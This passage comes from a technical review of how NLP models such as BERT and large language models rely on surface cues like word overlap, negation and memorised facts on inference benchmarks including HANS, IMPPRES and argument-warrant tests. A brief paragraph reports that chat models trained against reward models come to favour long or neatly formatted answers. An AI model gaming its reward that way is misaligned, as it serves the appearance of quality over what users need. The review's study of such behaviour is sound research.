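*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) used a similar design for a different task. Each item contains a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants (assumptions that connect a reason to a claim). The model has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below people without training in the task. The score was suspicious because the items require background knowledge that nobody had given BERT, such as what redirecting a search has to do with a monopoly.

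Niven and Kao measured how useful each word was as a cue. Coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in only one of the two warrants. Productivity is how often that warrant is the correct one. "Not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Someone who always picked the warrant with "not", and tossed a coin when "not" could not decide, would score

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 57%.

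In the test portion alone, "not" had a productivity of 52%, so relying on it would beat guessing by less than two percentage points. BERT must therefore have used other cues as well. Its best run still scored 71% when given only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason.

To remove the cues, the team added a mirrored copy of every test item, as in this reworded example:

| | Original | Mirrored copy |
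|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Right warrant | Rival search engines do not redirect people to Google | Every rival search engine redirects people to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Every rival search engine redirects people to Google | Rival search engines do not redirect people to Google |

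In the revised test set, each warrant appears once as the correct answer and once as the wrong one, so a model can't pick the correct answer from the warrant's wording alone. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT had learnt nothing about argument comprehension may be slightly too strong, because a model that ignored the "not" in the claim would choose the same warrant in both copies and score exactly 50%, however sensibly it had matched the warrant to the topic. The result does show that BERT's choice did not depend on what the argument was trying to prove, so it showed little that could be called comprehension. Mirroring the items doesn't remove every cue. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on mirrored items, it scored above chance again, which they attributed to patterns that combine the wording of the claim and the warrant.

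### A hundred runs of the same training

Fine-tuning is partly random because the new layer that produces the labels starts from random values and the training pairs arrive in random order. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only these two things. The 100 models scored similarly on ordinary MNLI items, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%, but ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS items where the lexical overlap rule is wrong. On subject-object swaps alone, they ranged from 0% to 66%.

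BERT's earlier 0% on swaps was thus at the bottom of a wide range, and a single run is weak evidence of what BERT can learn from MNLI. Picking out the best run would be just as misleading, and even that run was barely better than guessing on the lexical overlap items as a whole. The runs were fairly consistent on the other five groups of HANS items.

The two kinds of outcome appear to be distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites Juneja and colleagues, who analyzed the 100 models and found that those using word order and those relying on word overlap lay in separate basins. A basin is a region of possible settings where the training error is lower than in the surrounding settings. Ordinary training can end in either basin, and the MNLI score can't be used to tell which.

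Later work with BERT has found much the same. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning gave 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5%, give or take about 10 points, on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. Training length may also matter. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report an average of 52% on all of HANS over ten runs with the usual three passes through MNLI, but note that more than ten passes improved the score significantly.

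### Larger models on HANS

Large language models can attempt HANS without training on MNLI, which removes one source of the shortcuts. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports an early analysis of a model with 530 billion parameters. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, never did significantly better than chance, however many worked examples its prompt contained. Megatron-Turing reached 70.2% with two examples, and 78.6% after the researchers gave it more examples and corrected for its preference for one of the two answers.

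The examples helped partly by making the model more likely to answer "True" or "False" at all, which has nothing to do with grammar. The probability it gave to doing so rose from 70% with no examples to 100% with two. More examples helped considerably when some of them used the same construction as the tested item, but usually made the results worse when none did, except for the largest and best-trained version. The model seems to have picked up narrow patterns from its prompt, as GPT-3 may have done on MNLI.

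With 32 examples and the correction, Megatron-Turing got 97.5% of the subject-object swaps right. It also correctly rejected 81% of the clauses under "if" and 65% of the clauses outside it. But it had begun to make the opposite mistake:

| Construction | Correct when the hypothesis follows | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 75% | 95% |
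| Conjunction, hypothesis not an unbroken run ("The artist admired the professors and the manager") | 46% | 99% |
| Clause under a verb ("The professors knew/claimed that the scientist advised the tourist") | 82% | 80% |

The model rejected nearly all the false conjunctions, but this is weaker evidence of understanding because it also rejected more than half of the true ones. The last row is better evidence. The model mostly accepted the clause after verbs such as "knew" and rejected it after verbs such as "claimed", which a model using only the constituent rule could not do. Its worst result was 26%, on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the premise contains the hypothesis word for word.

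By 2025 a chat model could do better without being given any examples. Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each hypothesis followed from its premise, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Its HANS score was above the crowdworkers' average but well below the linguists'.

The same study shows how a HANS score can rise for the wrong reason. When the team added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, showing who did what to whom, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, and GPT-4o rejected more hypotheses on both datasets. Rejecting more hypotheses helps on HANS, where the typical mistake is accepting too many, but hurts on ordinary items, where two sentences can mean the same thing in different words.

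Size still matters among less capable models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models before any chat training. The models did poorly on HANS without examples, but a single example helped a great deal, and the larger models did better. The team found almost no HANS items in the training text of two models they had built themselves, so memorisation is unlikely to explain those two models' scores. Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, scored only 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Strengthening some of the internal components that link displaced words to their verbs, as in "the athlete who the judges saw", raised its score to 54.9%. This small gain suggests that the model had some relevant grammatical knowledge that it was not fully using.

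Word overlap may still influence larger models on figurative language, which is closer to pragmatic inference. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on inferences from metaphors tended to fall as the two sentences in an item shared less wording. The paper measures overlap by counting the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. This count also grows with sentence length, and accuracy was lower on longer sentences too, so the trend could reflect reliance on shared words, the difficulty of long sentences, or both. HANS avoids this problem by using short sentences with high overlap in every item.

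### Remembered facts and common verbs

A large model may also accept a hypothesis because it memorized it as true from its training data. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for this shortcut in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, using LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, all long since surpassed. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing it a premise. They then paired the hypothesis with a premise about the same people or things but with a randomly chosen verb phrase. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", but not from "George Bush resided in Texas".

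The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had called the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). In a hand check, about a tenth of the random premises did entail their hypotheses, so a few of the answers counted as errors were correct. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

Names seem to trigger recall of memorised text. Researchers replaced them with other names of the same type, turning "India exports tons of rice" into "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". The new sentence still entails "Helsinki exports Granny Smith". GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare replacements and 55.3% with common ones.

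To measure the effect on test scores, the team divided the items by whether a model relying on memory would choose the right label. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", which a model would also remember as true. In the reverse pair, "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", since a company can own something without having bought it, but the hypothesis is just as familiar. The table gives the scores on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the two right-hand columns, the names are replaced with labels such as "location X".

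| Model | Memory right | Memory wrong | Memory right, no names | Memory wrong, no names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

When the test items contained names and memory pointed to the wrong answer, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than chance. Removing the names improved the results of all three models (LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM) on those items. The effect also depends on the dataset. On RTE, PaLM lost less than four points when memory pointed to the wrong answer.

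A model could also use memory to imitate a scalar implicature. People may infer from "Some of Shakespeare's plays are tragedies" that not all of them are. A model that knows the plays can accept that conclusion without considering why the speaker said "some". Invented people and events, like Alex and the cookies, make this shortcut harder to use, although a model can still rely on what is generally plausible.

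McKenna and colleagues also tested the word-frequency cue, where a model accepts a hypothesis because its verb is more common than the premise's. With the names removed and the premises again random, the models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis had the more common verb. LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, so they must have learned both shortcuts from that training and not from an NLI dataset.

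The frequency cue still affected the newer models that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025. Even an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 scored 73.5 when the cue pointed to the right answer and 65.0 when it pointed to the wrong one, where chance is 50.

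## Why training favours surface cues

Training adjusts a model's internal settings to reduce its average error on the training examples. That error depends only on the model's answers, so a cue that nearly always works removes most of it and leaves little to gain from learning anything more. McCoy and colleagues made this argument about MNLI, and their counts show that the remaining gain may be small.

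### What the counts in MNLI imply

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. In 2,158 of them the premise entails the hypothesis, as the lexical overlap rule predicts, and in 261 it does not. On these pairs, a model that always answers "entailment" is right

2,158 / (2,158 + 261) ≈ 89%

of the time. The other 11% might still push a model towards a better rule, but 133 of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can deal with these by learning a second shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated. The two shortcuts together get

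(2,158 + 133) / 2,419 ≈ 95%

of the pairs right, provided the second one does no harm elsewhere. It would do harm on a pair such as "Jo didn't know that it was raining" and "It was raining", where the hypothesis is a presupposition and survives the negation. But MNLI contains few examples of this kind.

That leaves 128 pairs out of 392,702, or 0.03% of the training set. Getting them all right would raise training accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points, whereas BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI items varied by more than a point between training runs that differed only by chance. The real incentive is somewhat larger, because a better grasp of grammar would also help with other pairs. The counts also depend on how words are matched. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found 727 exceptions in MNLI,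 presumably by matching words more loosely, which would also turn up more pairs that fit the rule.

The shortcuts seem to come more from the training data than from the design of the models. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling a verb's subject from its object, yet in McCoy and colleagues' original test it got none of the subject-object swaps right. It probably had the grammatical information, but training on MNLI rarely required using it for inference. Design also matters somewhat, since a network that received each sentence's grammatical structure as input did better than two others trained on the same pairs.

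### Shortcut learning

The same thing happens well outside language. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learnt the locations and ignored the shapes. Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network might learn by where they work:

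| Rule for stars and moons | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | New pictures, different layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training picture | works | fails | fails |
| Go by location | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works |

A shortcut is a rule like the one about location. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set, so scores on it can't show whether a model has learned a shortcut or the intended rule.

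Shape predicted the labels as well as location did, but the network learned to use location. Geirhos and colleagues point to four influences on which rule a network learns: its structure, its training data, the measure of error and the method of reducing it. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, leaves little to gain from further learning once a simple rule predicts the labels. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes the settings in small steps that each reduce the error, and it tends to find simple rules first. The network's structure determines which rules are simple. Theirs had a separate connection for every position in the picture, which made location easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut.

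*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the simplest case, a linear model with one cue and one intended feature. The model favours the cue when

cue strength × (2α − 1) > strength of the intended feature.

A feature's strength is how prominent it is in the input, and α is the share of examples on which the cue is right. The term 2α − 1 is how often the cue is right minus how often it is wrong. When α is 89%, this is 0.78, so training favours the cue if it is about 1.3 times as prominent as the intended feature. Word overlap is surely much easier to detect than the relation between two meanings. BERT is not a linear model, so the number is only a rough guide.

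Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, take the amount of data into account as well. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

N is the number of examples, and the extra bits are those needed to correct the rule's predictions. A simple rule takes few bits to describe, but its mistakes add bits on every example, so a more accurate and more complicated rule gives a shorter total description only once there are enough examples.

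On the 2,419 overlap pairs in MNLI, a rule that gives entailment a probability of 89% needs about 0.49 more bits per pair than a perfect rule, or roughly 1,200 bits in all. On these pairs alone, an ideal learner would switch to a perfect rule only if describing it took less than 1,200 additional bits, which is about 150 characters of plain text. With the negation shortcut in place, the limit falls to about 700 bits. However, the number of bits needed to describe a rule depends on what the learner already knows, and a model that already represents subjects and objects may need few additional bits for the better rule.

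Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of coloured handwritten digits. As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on colour, a simple but unreliable cue, to relying on the digit's shape, at roughly the size the theory predicted. But more data did harm when the pictures carried watermarks that were hard to learn but predicted the label very well. Networks with enough data began to rely on the watermarks, which would be useless on pictures from elsewhere. More data also doesn't help if a surface cue predicts the label in every example. Geirhos and colleagues' network, for instance, would not have learned to use shape from more stars and moons in the same positions.

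### Problems that no single word should solve

One response is to demand data in which simple cues carry no information about the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should help predict the label in a language understanding task. If there are three labels, each should be correct for a third of the examples that contain a given word. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. In their example, the word "amazing" usually goes with praise in film reviews, but a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone, knowing that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence.

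Data written by people will rarely meet the condition. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but sometimes rejects one in which a certain word appears with an unexpected label. If there are two labels and the writer rejects such examples with probability r, the word ends up with its favoured label in a share of

1 / (2 − r)

of its uses. A writer who rejects half of them produces a share of two thirds instead of one half. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so collecting more examples in the same way leaves the bias as it was and only makes it easier to detect.

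The test for such a bias compares the observed share p̂ of a label among a word's n occurrences with the share p₀ expected without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose 40% of the SNLI pairs containing some word are entailments, where one would expect 33.3%. If the word occurs 100 times, z is 1.4, which could easily be chance. If it occurs 10,000 times, z is 14. Because Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, they set a strict threshold, a z of about 5. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which (before smoothing) would be equally modest in both cases because it depends only on the 40%.

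Very many words exceeded the threshold, including some that look harmless. "For" and "to" had the strongest links to the neutral label, and "there" had the strongest link to entailment. To test whether a model had learned such links, the team gave an SNLI-trained classifier single words instead of sentences. The 50 words most strongly linked to a label raised the probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the 50 least linked to it. For a classifier trained on the much smaller RTE dataset, the difference was 2 points. Gardner and colleagues admit that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

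In an XOR problem, the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is informative alone. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for a simple network that when the data also contain a cue that usually agrees with the label, gradient descent learns the cue first, and the cue then competes with the intended feature and eventually suppresses it. A scalar implicature resembles an XOR problem in that the word "some" alone does not determine whether the implicature arises.

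### What pretraining changes

Pretraining on large amounts of text makes models such as BERT less dependent on shortcuts. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MNLI for longer than usual. A BERT that started from random weights scored 50% on HANS, which is chance, while the pretrained models scored between 63% and 77%.

Tu and colleagues found that the pretrained models did better because they were better at learning from MNLI's few counterexamples, not because they had seen more varied language and could handle sentences unlike any in MNLI. When the team removed the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap from the training set, the models' scores on HANS fell, and once enough of these pairs were gone, most models scored close to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

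BERT also took longer to learn the counterexamples. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI items levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers commonly stop training when the ordinary score stops improving, so they may stop while the model still relies on the shortcut.

Models need more counterexamples when the counterexamples are harder. Tu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The training data contained 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings, and pretraining hardly helped. The test sentences were longer and more complicated than those in HANS, and even models trained directly on nearly 12,000 such pairs struggled to reach 90% accuracy. This is discouraging for pragmatic inference, where the counterexamples are subtle and rare in NLI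 data.

Longer training can help even though 128 pairs hardly affect the average in MNLI. Chou and Hoang (2026) offer an explanation in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. Once a shortcut works almost perfectly on the examples it fits, those examples produce almost no error, so nearly all further changes to the model's settings come from the exceptions. Chou and Hoang trained tiny transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to say whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to look only at the largest number.

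| Share of training examples on which the shortcut is right | One-layer model learns the true rule | Two-layer model learns the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs | 0% of runs |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The smaller model got stuck relying on the shortcut as the shortcut became more reliable. The larger one did best when the shortcut was right 90% of the time, close to the 89% for word overlap in MNLI. But these models made up to 15,000 passes through their data, and the data in the 90% setting included over 1,600 exceptions, all of the same kind. Chou and Hoang note that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

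Pretraining may also make the intended feature easier to use. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports this for an image model that had to tell cats from dogs when the animals' colour also predicted the answer. The model relied on colour without pretraining, but mostly on the kind of animal after pretraining on a large collection of photographs that included cats and dogs.

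Pretraining has its own biases, however. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), language models of different sizes and designs first learn how common each word is and which words tend to follow which, and only later learn more complex patterns. The paper adds that this may reflect a preference for frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in natural data. A preference for either simple or frequent patterns would help explain why the models McKenna and colleagues tested favoured hypotheses with common verbs.

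Later stages of training can add shortcuts. Developers often train chat models against a reward model, which scores their answers. *DynaCF* (2026) summarises evidence that reward models tend to favour long or neatly formatted answers, and that training against them can amplify this preference. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on a dataset of stories about characters' beliefs that allowed shortcuts. The models learnt the shortcuts whether they were trained to imitate correct answers or rewarded for producing them. They scored well on similar stories but failed when a question concerned one character's beliefs about another's beliefs. Their written reasoning was also worse than that of a model without the extra training.

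These were small models by the standards of late 2026, and no comparable theory explains what makes the largest ones rely on a cue or make an inference. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports no known general remedy for the preference for simple features and cites evidence that a larger model is not enough by itself. However, the largest models have been trained on far more counterexamples than MNLI contains, which should help a great deal according to Tu and colleagues' account.

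### When a cue is a shortcut

People also rely on wording when they draw scalar inferences. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, collected 1,363 utterances with "some" from recorded telephone calls. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how similar each utterance was in meaning to a version that said "some, but not all". A high rating means the original already suggested "not all". Fewer than half of the ratings were above the midpoint. Utterances with "some of" averaged 5, and those with "some" alone averaged 3.5.

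The difference makes sense because "some of the cashews" normally refers to cashews the listener already knows about, and asking whether Alex ate them all only makes sense with a definite set in mind. But "of" is only a probabilistic cue. "I like some country music" was rated 6.9 without it, while one speaker's remark about not being interested in "some of the Schwarzenegger stuff" was rated 2.9.

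In *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences*, Schuster, Chen and Degen (2019) trained a neural network on 954 of these utterances. The network had no component for reasoning about speakers, but its predictions for the other 408 correlated with people's ratings at 0.78. It had learnt several of the cues that Degen identified, and gave higher ratings to new sentences when they contained "of".

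The original participants had seen up to ten preceding utterances, but giving these to the network did not improve its predictions. Schuster and colleagues then asked new participants to rate the utterances without the earlier conversation. Their ratings correlated with the original ones at only 0.68 and clustered around the middle of the scale, so the original participants had been using information from the conversation that the network did not use.

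By Gardner and colleagues' standard, the link between "of" and a strong implicature would be spurious, because a single word predicts the answer. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this standard treats very different correlations alike. If most reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review in "The pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

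Eisenstein therefore separates two properties. A word is informative if it predicts the label in the data. The label is invariant to the word if changing the word would not change the label. A correlation is harmful when a word is informative but the label is invariant to it, as with "pizza". Removing every informative word is nearly impossible. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, it requires negated and plain sentences to be equally common in both positive and negative reviews, and real language has many more such conditions. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can show which correlations are harmful.

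Negation remains difficult on this account because adding "not" often changes the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words that help determine it but are not sufficient on their own. A model should ignore the first kind, but it needs to combine the second kind with the rest of the sentence. "Some", "of" and "not" belong to the second kind.

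In pragmatic inference, a cue can reasonably be called a shortcut if the model's answer still follows it when the context makes it irrelevant. The table applies this criterion to several cues.

| Cue | Answer it suggests | Context that removes its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| "Some of" | "not all" | The speaker adds that it was in fact all of them |
| The premise contains every word of the hypothesis | entailment | The words have different roles, as when subject and object are swapped |
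| Only the premise is negated | contradiction | The hypothesis is a presupposition, as in "Jo didn't know that it was raining" |
| "Nobody" in the hypothesis | contradiction | The premise describes an empty street |

Contrastive items can test whether a model relies on a surface cue if they keep the cue but change the right answer. They should be paired with what *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the answer stays the same. Otherwise, a model that changes its answer whenever a sentence is added would pass the contrastive items.

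Context often weakens a cue without making it irrelevant. *Lost ALL of your marbles?* (2015) cites an experiment by Degen and Goodman in which people inferred "not all" from "some" more often when the context raised the question of whether someone had found all of the marbles than when the question was whether they had found any. Such cases have no single right answer, and the best standard is whether the model's answers shift about as much as people's.

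A model can also fail because it did not process the added context correctly, so researchers need to check for this separately. And it can pass by learning another shortcut, such as "ignore 'some' if 'in fact' follows", much as a negation rule can account for half of the exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI. Passing is therefore better evidence when the test makes the cue irrelevant in several unrelated ways, including some that are unlikely to appear in the model's training data.

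## Presupposition and scalar implicature as sentence pairs

Two studies using the IMPPRES test set reached nearly opposite conclusions about models trained on MNLI. Jeretič and colleagues, who built the test set, concluded that BERT had learnt to draw several kinds of pragmatic inference. Kabbara and Cheung (2022), in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, edited the items and concluded that BERT and RoBERTa were using surface cues instead. Both models are now old, but the dispute shows how hard such results are to interpret. Much of the disagreement depends on how readily the models answer "neutral".

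### How much pragmatic inference MNLI contains

About 22% of the pairs in MNLI's development set contain a word that can trigger a presupposition, such as "regret" or "stopped". A model learns little from the trigger alone, though. For example, "Jo regretted selling the car" presupposes that Jo sold it, but a model can't learn this from a pair whose hypothesis is "Jo felt sad".

Jeretič and colleagues had three annotators trained in formal semantics and pragmatics examine 200 randomly chosen pairs. At least two agreed on only 8 presuppositions and 3 implicatures, and only one of these 11 was of a kind that IMPPRES tests. At least one annotator saw a pragmatic inference in 42% of the pairs, but a model could have learned something reliable from only about half of those. Most depended on general knowledge rather than particular words.

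The team reasoned that any success on IMPPRES probably draws on what BERT learnt in pretraining. This is plausible, but MNLI may have helped more than the count suggests. One relevant pair in 200 would mean roughly 2,000 in the whole training set, though an estimate based on a single pair is very rough. Tu and colleagues found that a few hundred counterexamples could change how a model handles word overlap.

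### Two right answers for "some"

A program generated the 25,500 sentence pairs in IMPPRES by filling templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. Some of the sentences are odd, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta", but the oddness is useful because a model can't do well just by judging which hypotheses are plausible.

The implicature part covers six kinds of word pair: "some" and "all", "or" and "and", "can" and "have to", smaller and larger numbers, adjectives such as "good" and "excellent", and verbs such as "run" and "sprint". Each target item has both a logical and a pragmatic label:

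| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| not all | some | neutral | entailment |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
| all | some | entailment | contradiction |
| not all | none | neutral | contradiction |
| none | not all | entailment | contradiction |

On the pragmatic reading, "some" rules out "all". Six control pairs, such as "all" and "none", are contradictions on either reading. They are meant to test whether a model understands negation and the difference between the two words, but a program that always answered "contradiction" would get all six right. It would also match the pragmatic label on four of the six target pairs.

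BERT passed the controls almost perfectly. On "some" and "all", 55% of its answers fitted the pragmatic reading, 36% fitted the logical one and 9% fitted neither. A program that always answered "contradiction" would have fitted neither on a third of the pairs, so BERT was not simply doing that. The 9% also limits how often BERT can have treated "not" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction. A sixth of the targets have "some" in the premise and "not all" in the hypothesis, and "contradiction" is wrong there on both readings. Those errors would count towards the 9%, so BERT can have answered "contradiction" on at most 54% of these pairs.

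Still, 55% is far from consistent. BERT's answers were more pragmatic when "some" was in the premise than when it was in the hypothesis, which is reasonable, since the premise is what somebody said and the hypothesis is only a conclusion to check. Its answers were also less pragmatic when a sentence contained a negation. That is harder to justify, because "not all" suggests "some" much as "some" suggests "not all".

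BERT did poorly on the other word pairs. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, answering "entailment" in both directions. In effect, it treated "These cats or those fish appear" as implying that both appear. It also treated the paired adjectives and verbs as synonyms. Its answers for "can" and "have to" were spread over all three labels, and its answers for numbers did not consistently fit either "at least two" or "exactly two". A model that does not distinguish "or" from the stronger "and" has no basis for inferring "not both". Reliance on word overlap would explain the synonym pattern, since the two sentences differ by a single word, but it would not explain why BERT mostly told apart sentences with "some" and "all", which also differ by a single word.

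### Presuppositions and their controls

The presupposition part tests each trigger in five kinds of premise: a plain statement, a negation, a question, a conditional and a statement of possibility. For "Jo's cat yawned" and its variants, the hypotheses are:

| Hypothesis | Right answer | Pairs in each set of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Jo has a cat | entailment | 5 |
| Jo doesn't have a cat | contradiction | 5 |
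| Amy has a cat | neutral | 5 |
| Jo's cat yawned (control) | contradiction after the negation, neutral after the question, conditional and possibility | 4 |

The controls matter because a model that ignored "Did" in "Did Jo's cat yawn?" would conclude that Jo has a cat, and so would seem to understand projection. Jeretič and colleagues therefore counted an answer as projection only if the model answered the matching control correctly and recognised the presupposition in the plain statement.

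On the items that passed this filter, BERT recognised the presupposition at least 80% of the time and rejected its negation over 90% of the time. However, a simple model that ignores word order recognised the presupposition at least 90% of the time. The team explains that a trigger usually creates its presupposition wherever it stands in the sentence, so a model can often succeed just by detecting the trigger. IMPPRES does not include the exceptions. No model reliably beat chance on hypotheses like "Amy has a cat".

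BERT's success varied greatly between triggers. In plain statements, it always recognised these three kinds:

- "Only Lucille went to Spain" presupposes "Lucille went to Spain".
- "Bill's handyman won" presupposes "Bill has a handyman".
- "It is Sandra who disliked Veronica" presupposes "Someone disliked Veronica".

BERT almost never accepted presuppositions about numbers, such as "Exactly two flowers bloomed" after "Both flowers that bloomed died". The team suspected that MNLI's workers had often used "exactly" in neutral hypotheses. If so, BERT might have failed because it had learned to treat the word as a cue for the neutral label.

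The successful examples share many words with their premises, and "Lucille went to Spain" appears in full in its premise. Overlap could therefore explain much of the pattern. It can't explain all of it, because BERT correctly answered "neutral" on most controls like "Did Jo's cat yawn?" paired with "Jo's cat yawned", where the two sentences overlap almost completely.

### Four edits

Kabbara and Cheung trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the presupposition items before and after four edits. For example, the hypothesis "Rose has a drawing" follows from the original premise, "Rose's drawing stunned the audience".

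| Edit | Premise after the edit | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the possessed noun | Rose stunned the audience | neutral |
| Replace names in the premise | Emma's drawing stunned the audience | neutral |
| Keep only the first half of the premise | Rose's drawing | unchanged |
| Shuffle the words of both sentences | audience Rose's the stunned drawing | unchanged |

They applied the possessive edit only to the set about possession, where accuracy fell from 70.6% to 62.4% for BERT and from 64.8% to 35.2% for RoBERTa. The other edits covered all nine sets. BERT's accuracies were:

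| Set | Original | Words shuffled | First half only | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession ("Bill's handyman") | 70.6% | 52.2% | 67.6% | 26.3% |
| Embedded question ("learned why Candice testified") | 66.4% | 52.3% | 50.2% | 28.6% |
| "It is … who", existence | 63.0% | 53.7% | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| "Only" | 62.3% | 52.7% | 32.9% | 39.4% |
| "All six" | 43.5% | 40.7% | 46.7% | 44.7% |
| "Both" | 32.6% | 34.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
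| Change of state ("escaped") | 30.4% | 27.8% | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| Possession, exactly one | 23.3% | 36.4% | 27.0% | 46.3% |
| "It is … who", exactly one | 11.1% | 21.8% | 36.0% | 20.3% |

Kabbara and Cheung took the drop after the possessive edit to mean that the models had not detected the deletion, but their breakdown of BERT's answers does not support this.

### Did BERT notice the missing possessive?

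The set has 1,900 pairs, and the edit makes "neutral" the right answer to every one of them. This is how BERT's answers moved:

| Answer before the edit | Number | Entailment after | Contradiction after | Neutral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 707 | 4 | 148 | 555 |
| Contradiction | 941 | 3 | 529 | 409 |
| Neutral | 252 | 0 | 30 | 222 |

The drawing's absence clearly affected BERT's answers. BERT dropped 703 of its 707 "entailment" answers, so their share of all answers fell from 37.2% to 0.4%. Of the 714 remaining errors, 529 were unchanged "contradiction" answers.

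The overall accuracies hide this because the two versions of the test have different right answers. Only 42% of the original pairs are neutral, and BERT got just 31.5% of those right, compared with 99% of the others. After the edit, it got 62.4% of an entirely neutral set right. Its accuracy on neutral pairs thus doubled while its overall accuracy fell. (The neutral pairs are not the same in both versions, so this does not mean that BERT had improved.)

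The drop may instead reflect a bias in BERT against answering "neutral". It gave that answer to only 252 of the 800 original pairs that called for it and, judging by the figures, never gave it wrongly. A model with this bias will lose points on any edit that makes "neutral" correct, even if it detects the edit. The bias would also fit the earlier finding that no model reliably beat chance on hypotheses like "Amy has a cat".

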